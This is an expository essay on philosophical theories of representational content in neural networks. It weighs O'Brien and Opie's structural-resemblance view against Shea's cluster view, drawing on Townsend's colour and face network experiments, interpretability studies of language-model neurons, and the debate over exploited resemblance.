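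To test this, they trained a series of networks with three hidden units on an easier task, using about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue. They then plotted the fan-ins beside the average spectrum of each colour. In the network they present as typical, the first hidden unit's fan-in has much the same shape as the average blue spectrum, the second's as the red, and the third's as the green. Where the average red spectrum is high, for instance, the corresponding weights in the second unit's fan-in are high relative to its other weights. O'Brien and Opie call this a structural resemblance, because the relative strengths of the weights are physical relations that mirror the relative intensities of the light.

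### How a fan-in compares an input with a template

The weighted sum that a hidden unit calculates is, apart from the bias, the dot product of its fan-in and the input. For a fan-in **w** and an input **x**,

**w** · **x** = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = |**w**| |**x**| cos *θ*

where |**w**| and |**x**| are the lengths of the two vectors and *θ* is the angle between them. If the lengths stay the same, the product is greatest when the vectors point in the same direction. O'Brien and Opie therefore describe a fan-in as a filter for inputs of a particular shape, with the unit's activity indicating how well an input matches.

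Suppose a spectrum contains only three numbers, for short, middle and long wavelengths. Three hidden units have the fan-ins (1, 2, 6) for red, (1, 6, 2) for green and (6, 2, 1) for blue. If a dark red card has the spectrum (0.1, 0.2, 0.6), the dot product of that spectrum and the red fan-in is 0.1 + 0.4 + 3.6 = 4.1. The same method gives the other products.

| Card | Spectrum | Red fan-in | Green fan-in | Blue fan-in |
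|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark red | (0.1, 0.2, 0.6) | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Dark green | (0.1, 0.6, 0.2) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Dark blue | (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Pale green | (0.5, 0.9, 0.6) | 5.9 | 7.1 | 5.4 |

In every row, the largest number is under the right colour, so an output layer that compares the three units could sort the cards correctly. However, the pale green card reflects more light than the dark red card and so excites the red unit more. The activity of one hidden unit therefore depends on brightness as well as resemblance. Comparing the units works here because the three fan-ins have equal lengths, so differences within a row depend only on the angles.

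Two fan-ins whose curves look equally similar to the average red spectrum can also have different effects on the unit. If we subtract 3 from every weight in the red fan-in, it becomes (−2, −1, 3), and its curve keeps exactly the same shape. But its dot product is now 1.4 with the dark red card and −0.1 with the pale green one, which reverses their ranking. If resemblance is to explain what the unit does, O'Brien and Opie need to specify which resemblance they mean.

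O'Brien and Opie conclude that the network meets their definition of computation. The fan-ins are representational vehicles because they resemble the average spectra, and this resemblance also drives the step from input to hidden layer. In their view, the weights resemble the domain all at once, while the activation patterns do so only over time, and the weights' resemblance is more fundamental.

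### Fan-ins in other colour networks

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. O'Brien and Opie print one set of three fan-ins and ask the reader to see the likeness. They don't report how strongly the fan-ins correlate with the average spectra, or how often other networks in the series matched them as well.

Training by backpropagation also makes some likeness to spectra almost inevitable. When the training program adjusts a fan-in in response to a card, it changes each weight in proportion to the card's reflectance at that wavelength, which adds a small positive or negative multiple of the card's spectrum to the fan-in. By the end of training, the fan-in is its random starting values plus a weighted sum of spectra. This would be true even if the colour labels had been shuffled before training. A good test would therefore be whether fan-ins resemble the average spectra more closely in properly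 trained networks than in networks trained on shuffled labels.

Townsend, whose thesis O'Brien and Opie supervised, noticed another limitation. Their network had exactly as many hidden units as colours, so each colour could have its own unit. He examined the fan-ins of networks trained to sort the same kind of spectra into five colours. In two networks with five hidden units, some fan-ins resembled average spectra to varying degrees, but others didn't. In networks with two, three, four and 25 hidden units, he found no clear likeness, and some fan-ins had erratic shapes.

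Townsend also judged the curves by eye, so he may have missed matches that a numerical measure would reveal. But the number of hidden units supports his doubts, since a network with only two or three can't have a separate template for each of five colours. Laakso and Cottrell's original network sorts five colours accurately with three hidden units, so accurate sorting doesn't require one template per colour.

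Townsend suggests that the average spectra may be spread over several fan-ins in complicated combinations, which fits how backpropagation builds fan-ins out of spectra. The fan-ins' erratic shapes may be remnants of the random starting weights, since adding smooth spectra to a jagged curve doesn't make it smooth.

O'Brien and Opie could say that such combinations also resemble something in the domain. Subtracting the green fan-in in the table from the red one gives (0, −4, 4). This resembles neither average spectrum, but its dot product is 1.6 with the dark red card, −1.6 with the dark green one and −1.2 with the pale green one, so its sign separates red from green regardless of brightness. We could say that it represents the contrast between the two colours.

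This reply makes the theory fit more networks but less informative. Because training builds every fan-in partly out of spectra, a given fan-in will almost always resemble some combination of them. To show that this resemblance matters, O'Brien and Opie would have to identify the relevant combination before looking at the fan-in, perhaps by working out which contrasts the task requires.

### Templates and causes

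Even if all of a network's fan-ins matched the average spectra, Ramsey could still say that a causal description of the network is enough. The pins of a lock match the notches of its key, and the lock opens because of this match, but few people would say that the pins represent the key. Similarly, we can predict a hidden unit's activity from its weights and the input without knowing that the weights resemble red cards.

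O'Brien and Opie's answer depends on their theory of content. They argue that resemblance both determines a fan-in's content and drives the processing, so content drives the processing. Someone who accepts the first premise has reason to accept the conclusion. But Ramsey asked why we should think weights have content at all, and pointing to a fit between a template and an input answers him only if we already agree that such a fit can amount to representation.

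A better answer concerns the network's success rather than the activity of one unit. The weights and the input explain why a unit's activity is 0.75 for a certain card, but they don't by themselves explain why units with these weights can sort cards that weren't used in training. A likeness between the fan-ins and the typical spectra of red, green and blue surfaces would explain this, and it would also explain some mistakes. If the 25 red cards used in training were unusually orange, the fan-in would match orange too well, and the network might misclassify new cards. We could then describe the fan-in as representing red surfaces inaccurately. The philosophers who require an exploited correspondence build this kind of explanation into their definition of representation, because an exploited correspondence is a match that the system's processing depends on and that helps explain its success.

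Even so, the lock's maker could explain why the lock admits the right keys by pointing to the fit between its pins and the keys' notches. The appeal to success gives a reason to mention the resemblance, but it doesn't show that everything with a useful resemblance is a representation. O'Brien and Opie can add that the fan-ins change how the network is disposed to respond to coloured surfaces, as O'Brien's account of interpretation requires. But the lock's pins also affect how it responds to keys, so this doesn't clearly separate the network from the lock.

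Weights raise a further difficulty for the distinction between structural and functional resemblance. O'Brien and Opie want content to rest on physical relations among vehicles, rather than on what the vehicles cause. But a weight measures how strongly one unit affects another, so to say that one weight is three times another is to compare their effects. In a brain, physical differences between synapses presumably underlie differences in weight, and O'Brien and Opie could appeal to those. They would then have to show that the physical differences, and not only their effects, mirror the spectra.

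### Fan-ins beyond the first layer

The fan-ins of the colour network are easy to interpret because each weight belongs to a known wavelength. In a deeper network, a unit in the tenth layer receives the activities of units in the ninth. Its fan-in is still a list of weights, and the unit still calculates a dot product, but the weights no longer correspond to physical measurements.

Researchers who study language models nonetheless describe these fan-ins much as O'Brien and Opie did. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), for example, describes a neuron's input weights as measuring how well an input matches a learned pattern. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tried to identify the patterns that neurons match. They sampled 100 neurons from each of four layers, two in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct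 and two in Google's Gemma-2-2B-it.

A language model has a vector for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which it uses to score how likely that word or fragment is to come next. Avrahamy and colleagues took the dot product of a neuron's weights with each of these vectors. The weights often mixed several concepts, so they searched for directions close to the original weights that gave extreme scores to only a few words or fragments, and called these directions "vocabulary channels".

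To test a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe it and write 40 short texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the fitting texts excited the neuron significantly more than the others did. In the two layers of Llama, 71% and 58% of channels passed, and in the two layers of Gemma, 46% and 47% did. Between 17% and 25% of random channels passed. They also found that removing a channel from a neuron's weights reduced the neuron's response to matching inputs while preserving its responses to others.

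These results support the idea that a fan-in acts as a filter well beyond the first layer, although in Gemma more than half of the channels failed. They also fit Townsend's suggestion that a single fan-in may combine several templates. But they don't extend O'Brien and Opie's structural resemblance. In the colour network, the relative strengths of the weights mirrored the relative intensities of light at different wavelengths, whereas Avrahamy and colleagues found that weights line up with the model's own vectors for words. A fan-in that lines up with the vector for "dog" matches something inside the model, and this connects it with dogs only if the vector already represents them.

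In deeper layers, then, the content of weights seems to depend on the content of activation patterns, rather than being more fundamental. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes a practical version of this dependence. A weight matrix can usually be divided into parts in many ways, and the weights alone don't show which parts the model uses, so the paper uses the model's activations to guide the division.

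The last layer of an image classifier offers a closer counterpart to the red, green and blue templates. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) discusses neural collapse, an arrangement that often appears when training continues after a classifier has fitted all its examples. The weights leading into each output unit then point in the same direction as the average activation pattern of that unit's category, measured from the centre of all the categories, so in this respect each category has an almost perfect template. Neural collapse is common in practice, although Garrod and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model with enough layers and categories, other arrangements can score better on the measure that training implicitly optimises.

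Under neural collapse, the average activation patterns of all the categories are equally far apart. A colour classifier in this state would place red no nearer to orange than to green. Its weights would match its activation patterns and its answers could be correct, but the distances between categories would not reflect how similar the colours are.

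## The rival view that clusters carry the content, and a test on colour networks

In neural collapse, a classifier's hidden patterns form a tight cluster for each category, and the output layer only has to separate the clusters. This suggests a simpler theory of content than O'Brien and Opie's. Perhaps a pattern represents red because it belongs to the cluster that red things produce, wherever that cluster lies in relation to the others.

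The philosopher Nicholas Shea defends a theory of this kind in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), and in an article, *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007). Shea thought philosophers had tried to ascribe contents to networks without being clear about which things inside a network bear them, so he began with those things, the vehicles of content.

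Shea thinks a good description of the vehicles has to ignore the details of particular weights, concern the mechanism by which the network works, apply to other networks trained on the same task, and help explain how a network gives right answers for inputs outside its training set. Single hidden units don't meet these requirements. In the toy network for coloured patches, the first hidden unit responded most to red and almost as much to orange, so its meaning would have to be something like "red or, to a lesser degree, orange". Shea objects that such contents look nothing like those we ascribe to people, that adding one unit changes the content of every pattern, and that two networks rarely end up with the same contents.

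Clusters of activation patterns are better candidates for the vehicles of content. Shea observes that, after training, the hidden-layer patterns for correctly classified inputs often fall into fairly distinct groups, and he takes these groups to be the vehicles. Because the weights leading out of the hidden layer are fixed by then, patterns that lie close together produce similar activity in the next layer. A cluster in a three-dimensional space can also correspond to one in a ten-dimensional space if the same inputs produce both, so the networks need not have the same number of hidden units.

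Suppose we show a trained network a new red card. Its spectrum differs from every spectrum in the training set, but if its hidden pattern falls in the cluster for red, the rest of the processing goes much as it did for the red training cards, and the network answers "red". The answer is correct because the new card shares a property with those cards. We have to mention that property to explain the network's success, and Shea takes this as a reason to say that the cluster represents it. The account also allows for error, since a network represents an orange card as red if the card's pattern falls in the red cluster.

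Clusters can represent distinctions that the output layer doesn't make. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Its output layer distinguished individual speech sounds. When they grouped the hidden layer's activity patterns by distance, the vowels formed one large group and the consonants another. On Shea's view, the hidden layer had sorted sounds into vowels and consonants as a step towards producing the output.

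Townsend reports that the 2007 article denies that a cluster's relations to other clusters determine its content. A cluster represents the category it is most strongly associated with, and it has this content because of the contents of the output layer. Two networks can therefore share a cluster with the same content even if none of their other clusters match. In his thesis, Shea also made content depend partly on the circumstances in which a network developed, whereas O'Brien and Opie's definition of structural resemblance doesn't mention a network's history.

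Townsend reports Opie's objection to the cluster view. A network processes one activation pattern at a time, never a whole cluster, so it is hard to see how a cluster's content could influence anything. Townsend replies on Shea's behalf that each pattern in a cluster could be a vehicle with the same content. O'Brien and Opie would still disagree, because on their theory two patterns in the red cluster can differ in content. For example, one might represent a slightly more orange red than the other.

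### Regions bounded by the output layer

Clusters aren't always easy to identify. Townsend plotted the hidden patterns of several colour networks with two or three hidden units and found that they crowded into the corners and along the edges of the activation space, sometimes with no clear gap between neighbouring colours. Shea accepts that clusters may have vague boundaries. But patterns that are close together also don't always get the same response from the next layer, because they can fall on opposite sides of the line at which the network's answer changes.

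Azhar (2016), whose theory Townsend also describes, uses the output layer to draw the boundaries. In his example, a network has two hidden units, with activities *h*₁ and *h*₂, and one output unit, with activity tanh(2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ + 0.3). The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. The sign of the output determines the category, so the boundary is the line 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ + 0.3 = 0. The patterns (0, −0.05) and (0, −0.15) are only 0.1 apart, but the network puts them in different categories because the sum inside the tanh is 0.15 for the first and −0.15 for the second. The pattern (0.9, 0.9) is in the same category as (0, −0.05), although they are 1.31 apart. With more output units, such boundaries divide the space into many-sided regions, which Azhar calls polytopes.

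A region may contain some patterns from the wrong category, so Azhar needs a rule for deciding what it represents. He uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For a category *x* and a region *y*, he calculates

*p*(*x*, *y*) log₂[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that an input belongs to the category, *p*(*y*) the probability that its pattern falls in the region, and *p*(*x*, *y*) the probability of both. The region's content is the category with the highest value.

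Suppose a network receives five red and five green cards, all equally often. The patterns for the red cards and one green card fall in region A, and those for the other four green cards fall in region B. For region A, the value for red is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/(0.5 × 0.6)) = 0.37, and the value for green is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/(0.5 × 0.6)) = −0.16. Region A therefore has the content that a red card has appeared, and the network misrepresents the one green card whose pattern falls there. For region B, the value for green is 0.4 and the value for red is 0, because no red card's pattern falls there.

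Azhar calls this informational content and doesn't claim it is the same as representational content. But he agrees with Shea that we can work out what a region or cluster stands for without considering where it lies relative to the others.

### Two networks that agree about every card

Networks K and N, which illustrated Laakso and Cottrell's method of comparing distances, also illustrate this disagreement. In both networks, the patterns for red, orange, green and blue lie at the corners of the same rectangle, but orange and green have swapped corners. If every card of a given colour produces a pattern very close to that colour's corner, each network could have an output layer that names every card correctly, because a straight line can separate any corner of a rectangle from the other three. K and N would then give the same answers, even though red is nearer to orange than to green in K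 and nearer to green than to orange in N.

On Shea and Azhar's view, the two networks represent the same things, because each has a cluster that red cards produce and that leads to the answer "red". The contents differ on O'Brien and Opie's view, because the patterns in K are related to one another differently from those in N. If these relations help to determine content, N represents red as more like green than like orange. N then misrepresents red in a way that never affects how it classifies a red card, which critics of O'Brien and Opie may find hard to accept.

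The arrangement of the clusters could still affect behaviour when a network is disturbed. Suppose the activity of the first hidden unit rises by 0.2 while each network is processing a red card. The pattern moves from the red corner at (0.1, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.1), which is closer to the corner at (0.4, 0.1). That corner is orange in K and green in N, so K is likely to output "orange" and N "green". O'Brien and Opie can therefore say that the two networks differ in what they are disposed to do, and not only in where their patterns lie. Shea can answer that the positions of the clusters cause these mistakes without being part of what the clusters represent.

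This example doesn't decide between the theories, but experiments can test whether training leaves clusters in a random arrangement. If it did, few networks would have the resemblance that O'Brien and Opie's theory depends on.

### How far Laakso and Cottrell's networks agreed

Laakso and Cottrell had already compared the hidden patterns of many colour networks in experiments published in 1998 and, at greater length, in 2000. Their first experiment used four input codes for the cards, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species. Three of the codes gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits or as graded activity across groups of five units. The fourth gave only the card's number in the list, so card 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5). This number carried some information about colour because the list was sorted by colour.

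They trained five networks on each code. Distances in networks with the same code correlated at more than 0.87, and distances in networks with different intensity codes at more than 0.8. The intensity codes were themselves alike, which makes the agreement across them less surprising. Distances among the decimal inputs correlated almost perfectly with those among the graded inputs, and at about 0.6 with those among the binary ones. The card numbers are a harder test, since distances among them had almost no correlation with distances among the other inputs. Distances in networks trained on card numbers correlated somewhat less with those in the other networks.

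In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks that used the same code had an average correlation of 0.93, whatever their size. But networks trained on decimals now correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on card numbers. Laakso and Cottrell think this was probably because they had trained the networks for less time. If so, a common task leads to a common arrangement only after enough training, at least when the inputs are very different.

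The measure also makes it difficult to use these results against Shea. It compares the distances between every two cards, including cards of the same colour. In any network with tight clusters, two red cards are close together and a red card and a blue one are far apart, so two such networks will correlate to some degree however they arrange their clusters. Suppose K and N each receive three cards of each of the four colours, and cards of the same colour produce identical patterns within each network. Of the 66 pairs of cards, the 12 same-colour pairs have a distance of zero in both networks. The correlation between the two networks' distances is then 0.63 over all the pairs, although it is −1 over the pairs of different colours. High figures like Laakso and Cottrell's may therefore partly reflect shared clusters, which Shea's theory already predicts.

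### Face networks that share only their clusters

Townsend avoided this problem by also comparing category prototypes, the average activation patterns of all the inputs in each category. Comparing only the distances between prototypes leaves out how close inputs within a category are to each other. This comparison gave the correlation of 0.07 for his face networks with 5 to 25 hidden units.

When Townsend compared the distances between all the photographs instead, the same networks' distances had an average correlation of 0.83 for one collection and 0.74 for the other. Within each person's photographs, the averages were only 0.08 and 0.23, so the networks shared little beyond their clusters.

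Churchland's measure, which is based on the proportional difference between corresponding distances, gave Townsend high similarities of 0.94 and 0.93 for the same prototypes. An average of 0.94 means that corresponding distances typically differed by about as much as 0.94 and 1.06. Distances can match this closely and still be almost uncorrelated only if they vary little within each network. The small networks therefore seem to have placed everyone at roughly the same distance from everyone else, much as in neural collapse, with small variations that differed from one network to the next.

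Shea's theory fits these networks well, because it gives them the same contents despite their different arrangements. O'Brien and Opie could say that each network still resembles the domain in a minimal way, since photographs of the same person lie closer together than photographs of different people. But any network with clusters has this much resemblance, so it gives no reason to prefer their theory to Shea's. The networks with 80 hidden units fit O'Brien and Opie's theory better, because they share an arrangement. Townsend suggests that the smaller networks may have lacked the capacity to encode relations that their task didn't require.

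### Townsend's colour networks

Townsend's main experiment used 660 colour networks in six groups. He took spectra from two sets of Munsell colour cards. One set, from which Laakso and Cottrell had drawn their training spectra, had 627 cards in five hues, with 61 measurements of each card. The other had 1,269 cards in ten hues, with 421 measurements of each. For each set, he trained one group of networks to identify a card's hue, another its lightness and a third its saturation, which is the strength of its colour. The networks had between 2 and 25 hidden units in two of the groups and between 5 and 25 in the other four. In each group, Townsend trained five networks of each size from different starting weights.

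The table gives the average results for each group. All the figures below the accuracy row are correlations between distances.

| | 5 hues | 8 lightness levels | 7 saturation levels | 10 hues | 8 lightness levels | 7 saturation levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in the set | 627 | 627 | 627 | 1,269 | 1,269 | 1,269 |
| Networks | 120 | 120 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Accuracy on new cards | 99.4% | 97.4% | 80.9% | 96.9% | 99.8% | 87.4% |
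| Between networks, all cards | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Between networks, prototypes | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Between networks, within categories | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Input and hidden prototypes | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Hidden prototypes and domain | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In colour networks trained on the same task, the distances between prototypes match closely from one network to another, unlike in the small face networks. These colour networks were just as small, so limited capacity can't fully explain the face results. The difference may arise because lightness and saturation each vary along a single line, and hue around a circle, so a few units are enough to preserve the order, whereas faces differ in many ways at once.

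The agreement also holds between networks trained on different sets of cards. Townsend compared the networks that sorted five hues with those that sorted ten, using only the five hues they had in common. The prototypes correlated at 0.90, although the ten-hue networks also had to distinguish five intermediate hues. For lightness and saturation, the correlation was 0.97.

Townsend also compared networks that had learned different tasks from the same cards. Hue and lightness networks correlated at 0.17 in the smaller set and 0.07 in the larger, lightness and saturation networks at 0.33 and 0.37, and hue and saturation networks at 0.57 and 0.40. He concludes, correctly, that the arrangement depends on the task, but Shea would expect the same result, since a hue network groups pale red cards with dark red ones and a lightness network groups them with pale green ones. Because the tasks have no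 categories in common, the comparisons covered all the cards, so different clusters would lower the correlation however the clusters were related to one another.

### Comparing the prototypes with the colours

Agreement between networks doesn't show that any of them resembles the domain. O'Brien and Opie had not compared the networks with the domain, but Townsend did. For hue, he spaced the Munsell hues equally around a circle, in the order red, yellow, green, blue and purple for the smaller set, and measured the straight-line distances between them. For lightness and saturation, he used the differences between the numbers the Munsell system assigns. He then correlated these distances with the distances between the networks' hidden prototypes. The average correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.97.

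Five hues give only ten distances. On a regular pentagon in a circle of radius 1, neighbouring hues are 1.18 apart and all other pairs are 1.90 apart, so the five-hue test mostly measures whether each prototype is closer to its two neighbours than to the other two hues. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for Townsend's average correlation of 0.89, because placing the same five hues around the circle in any other order gives distances that correlate with his at 0.2 or less. The ten-hue test is more demanding, with 45 distances, and those networks averaged 0.97.

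The networks can't have learned this order from the category labels. During training, the correct output for each category is 1 for that category's unit and 0 for all the others, so the correct outputs for any two categories are equally far apart. Training doesn't reward a hue network any more for placing red near yellow than for placing it near green.

The order probably comes at least partly from the spectra. Townsend averaged the spectra in each category to get input prototypes, and the distances among these correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with the distances among the hidden prototypes. Much of the arrangement is therefore already present in the average spectra. Townsend points out that calculating input prototypes imposes the task's categories on the inputs. This explains why the same hue networks show correlations of only 0.20 to 0.30 between their input and hidden layers when he includes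 every card.

To measure how much the networks add, we would need to know how closely the average spectra themselves match the hue circle. In one of Townsend's five-hue networks, the hidden prototypes correlated at 0.76 with the average spectra and 0.89 with the circle, so the correlation between the average spectra and the circle could be anything from 0.38 to 0.97. At the upper end, training would have added nothing to the resemblance. Untrained networks would also be a useful comparison, since a hidden layer with random weights might preserve part of the arrangement.

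There is some evidence that the networks do more than reproduce the arrangement of the average spectra. If the spectra were the only source of agreement, and each network distorted them randomly and independently, two networks that each correlated at 0.76 with the spectra would correlate at about 0.58 with each other. Townsend's five-hue networks correlated at 0.92, so something else must make them alike. It needn't be the relations among hues, because the networks had the same design and training method and might all have distorted the spectra in the same way.

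An inherited resemblance would weaken the idea that training builds up a resemblance because the task requires one. It wouldn't be a problem for O'Brien and Opie's theory itself. A photocopy of a map represents the same town as the original, even though nobody surveyed the streets again to make the copy.

The result also depends on what Townsend chose to compare the networks with. He describes the Munsell relations as an objective account of human colour judgements, and an equally spaced circle is a reasonable choice for hue. But the hues could also be spaced by how often people confuse them, or each card could be located in a three-dimensional colour space that combines hue, lightness and saturation. Townsend tried a three-dimensional comparison, but found the results harder to interpret. O'Brien and Opie had described a resemblance to spectra. On the prototype comparison, however, the hidden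 layers of the hue networks match the circle (0.89 and 0.97) better than they match the average spectra (0.76 and 0.81), so they seem to resemble colours more than spectra.

O'Brien and Opie supervised Townsend's thesis, so it would be good if someone else repeated the colour experiment, although Townsend did report results that were awkward for them. The experiment's main weaknesses are the missing comparisons, which another researcher could add without much trouble.

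### Whether a common arrangement determines content

Suppose the results hold up, and colour networks reliably arrange their clusters as the Munsell system arranges colours. Townsend thinks this contradicts Shea's view that relations between clusters don't matter. But Shea's claim is about what determines a cluster's content, so he can accept that the clusters are arranged in this order for some other reason.

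On almost every computer keyboard, for example, the number keys along the top run from 1 to 9, matching the order of the numbers. Yet the 5 key stands for 5 because pressing it enters a 5, not because it lies between the 4 and the 6. If the keys were in a random order, the 5 key would still stand for 5. Similarly, a cluster might represent red because of the inputs that produce it and the answer it leads to, and its position between purple and yellow might be a by-product of how networks learn from spectra.

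O'Brien and Opie can reply that people gave the keys their meanings, and nobody does this for a network's hidden layer. Shea relies on the output layer here, but modellers decide what the output units stand for, and brains have no modellers. According to Townsend, Shea says which content we should ascribe to a cluster but doesn't try to explain what gives the cluster that content. The two theories are therefore not complete rivals, since Shea could be right that the red cluster represents red, and O'Brien and Opie could still be right that resemblance is needed to explain why. The keyboard example shows only that a consistent match isn't enough to establish their explanation.

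Townsend's case for structural resemblance rests more on completeness. The networks were trained only to separate categories, yet they repeatedly placed similar ones close together. He argues that a full explanation of how the networks operate must account for this, and that theories that ignore the relations between clusters do not. The same applies within categories, where distances in different networks correlated at 0.48 to 0.81. If every pattern in the red cluster had the same content, an account of what the network represents would leave out this shared structure. Townsend adds that these patterns need closer study to establish whether the differences between them match differences between the cards.

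Shea can account for some of the structure with clusters inside larger clusters, like those for vowels and consonants in NETtalk. This works less well for lightness. Level 5 lies between levels 4 and 6, so it would have to share one larger cluster with level 4 and another with level 6, and so on along the scale. Distances describe such an order much more simply. But this simpler description can help explain how the network developed without being part of an account of what it represents.

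Townsend's demand for completeness is fair, but it doesn't show that the arrangement helps the networks with their tasks. The arrangement of prototypes was more alike across his saturation networks than across his five-hue networks (0.98 against 0.92), yet the saturation networks were much less accurate (81% against 99% in the smaller set). Saturation may be harder to judge from a spectrum, so this comparison proves little by itself. The small face networks are clearer evidence, because they succeeded with almost no common arrangement. Townsend accepts that the colour networks make no explicit use of the relations between their categories, and he calls these relations "unexploited content", a term from the philosopher Robert Cummins. O'Brien and Opie had suggested that structural resemblance may give a network its abilities, but an arrangement can't do that if the output layer doesn't use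 it.

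## The view that a resemblance represents only if it is used

Many philosophers who share O'Brien and Opie's interest in resemblance would deny that the distances in Townsend's colour networks represent anything, because the networks don't use them. On this view, a match between two sets of relations contributes to content only if a system's success depends on it. Shea, who had earlier defended the cluster view, developed a version of this requirement in a 2018 book.

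Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, breaks Shea's account into three conditions. First, a relation among vehicles must match a relation among things in the world. Second, some component of the system must be sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, so that this relation affects what the system does next. Third, these two facts must help explain how the system succeeds at a task. Shea also wants the sensitivity to be systematic, meaning that the system treats the relation the same way no matter which vehicles it relates.

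### A rat that plans its route

The usual example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each of these neurons fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly and so tend to be active together, and this pattern of co-activation matches how near the places are to each other. Place cells also fire in sequence when the rat isn't going anywhere. Some models of route planning propose that the rat tries out alternative routes in this way and picks the shortest.

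Suppose a maze has two routes from the nest to some food, one through place A and the other through B and then C. In the rat's hippocampus, the cell for each place excites the cell for the next place on the route. If activity starts at the nest cell and crosses one connection at a time, it reaches the food cell in two steps through A and in three through B and C, so the rat takes the route through A. The planning process uses each connection to stand for a stage of a journey. It would work just as well if the cells had different colours or positions, provided they kept their connections, because it doesn't respond to colour or position.

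Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that in cases like this the similarity between map and maze is a cause of the rat's success. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which one variable causes another if, in some circumstances, changing the first and nothing else would change the second. Here the variables are how similar the map is to the maze and how well the rat finds its food. They imagine an experimenter distorting the co-activation pattern of a rat that has already learned a maze, which should make the rat do worse in proportion to the distortion. They expect greater similarity to improve performance only up to a point, since a map that showed everything would be too demanding to use.

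Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the structure of the rat's brain determines what the rat does, but whether this succeeds also depends on the maze. This is their answer to the seemingly simpler view that the brain's structure causes the success, since that is all the experimenter changes. For instance, an experimenter might add a strong connection from the nest cell to the cell for C, although a wall separates the two places. The planner now finds a two-step route through C, and the rat will sometimes run into the wall. If the experimenter also opens a door in the wall, the same connection gives the rat a second short route. The change to the brain is identical in both cases, so the brain's structure alone can't explain why the connection does harm only when there is no door.

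This is still a thought experiment, and the evidence about real rats is incomplete. Shea has accepted the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's point that we need more detail about how rats use their place cells before we can conclude that the cells amount to a map.

### Rearranging a thermostat

O'Brien used the bending strip of a thermostat as a simple example of a resemblance in use. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think the strip is only a detector, which works as long as each of its states occurs in the right conditions and has the right effect, regardless of how the states are related to one another. They imagine altering the strip so that its bend at 33 degrees is closer to its bend at 17 than to its bend at 34. The thermostat would work as well as before if each bend still corresponded to its own temperature and still put the furnace in the right state.

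The second "if" matters because an ordinary thermostat has a fixed contact. Suppose the strip touches the contact whenever the room is colder than 20 degrees. If the bend at 33 degrees became much like the bend at 17, the strip would touch the contact and turn on the furnace in a hot room, unless someone changed the switch as well. But the bends for 25, 30 and 33 degrees could be swapped and the furnace would still stay off at those temperatures, since the strip doesn't touch the contact in any of those positions. The thermostat therefore depends only on which bends lie on which side of the contact, which is a small part of the resemblance.

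Shea asks for a systematic response because a rat could also manage with a scrambled map if someone rewired its planner to suit. The normal planner applies one rule to every connection. The rewired planner would need a separate instruction for each pair of places, and it would no longer use the connections to determine nearness at all.

How much the view excludes depends on how strictly we define use. Artiga describes crickets with a cell that fires much faster when it detects a bat's ultrasound. In a loose sense, the cricket uses a match between the cell's two firing rates and the presence or absence of ultrasound. Yet if a drug changed the ratio of the two rates from 50 to 100, the cricket would escape just as often, as long as the cell still fired faster at the right times. Artiga therefore proposes a stricter test, drawn from Shea and from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski. We have evidence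 that a system uses a match between relations if strengthening the match makes success more likely and weakening it makes success less likely.

A bee's learned association between yellow and nectar passes this test, because the bee does better when a strong association corresponds to a dependable link between yellow flowers and nectar. Most defenders of structural representation wanted a more sophisticated mechanism. Shea's sensitivity condition probably excludes the bee, which seems to have no component that responds to the strength of the association as such. But Artiga worries that once theorists add enough conditions to get the cases they want, the conditions may provide the explanation instead of the resemblance. He also observes that philosophers who find matches in neural networks, including Churchland, have not yet shown that a network performs worse when the match between relations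 is weakened and the other correspondences are left unchanged.

### Moving the colours in a network

In a colour network, each output unit computes a weighted sum of the activities in one hidden pattern. It never receives the patterns for red and orange together, so it can't respond to the distance between them. It responds to which side of a boundary the current pattern falls on. If its weights line up with the average pattern for red, as they do in neural collapse, it also in effect compares the current pattern with a template for red. This still isn't a response to how far red lies from orange. Shea accepts that a system can respond systematically and usefully to a whole range of states, but he doesn't think this makes the relation between two of those states a representation in its own right.

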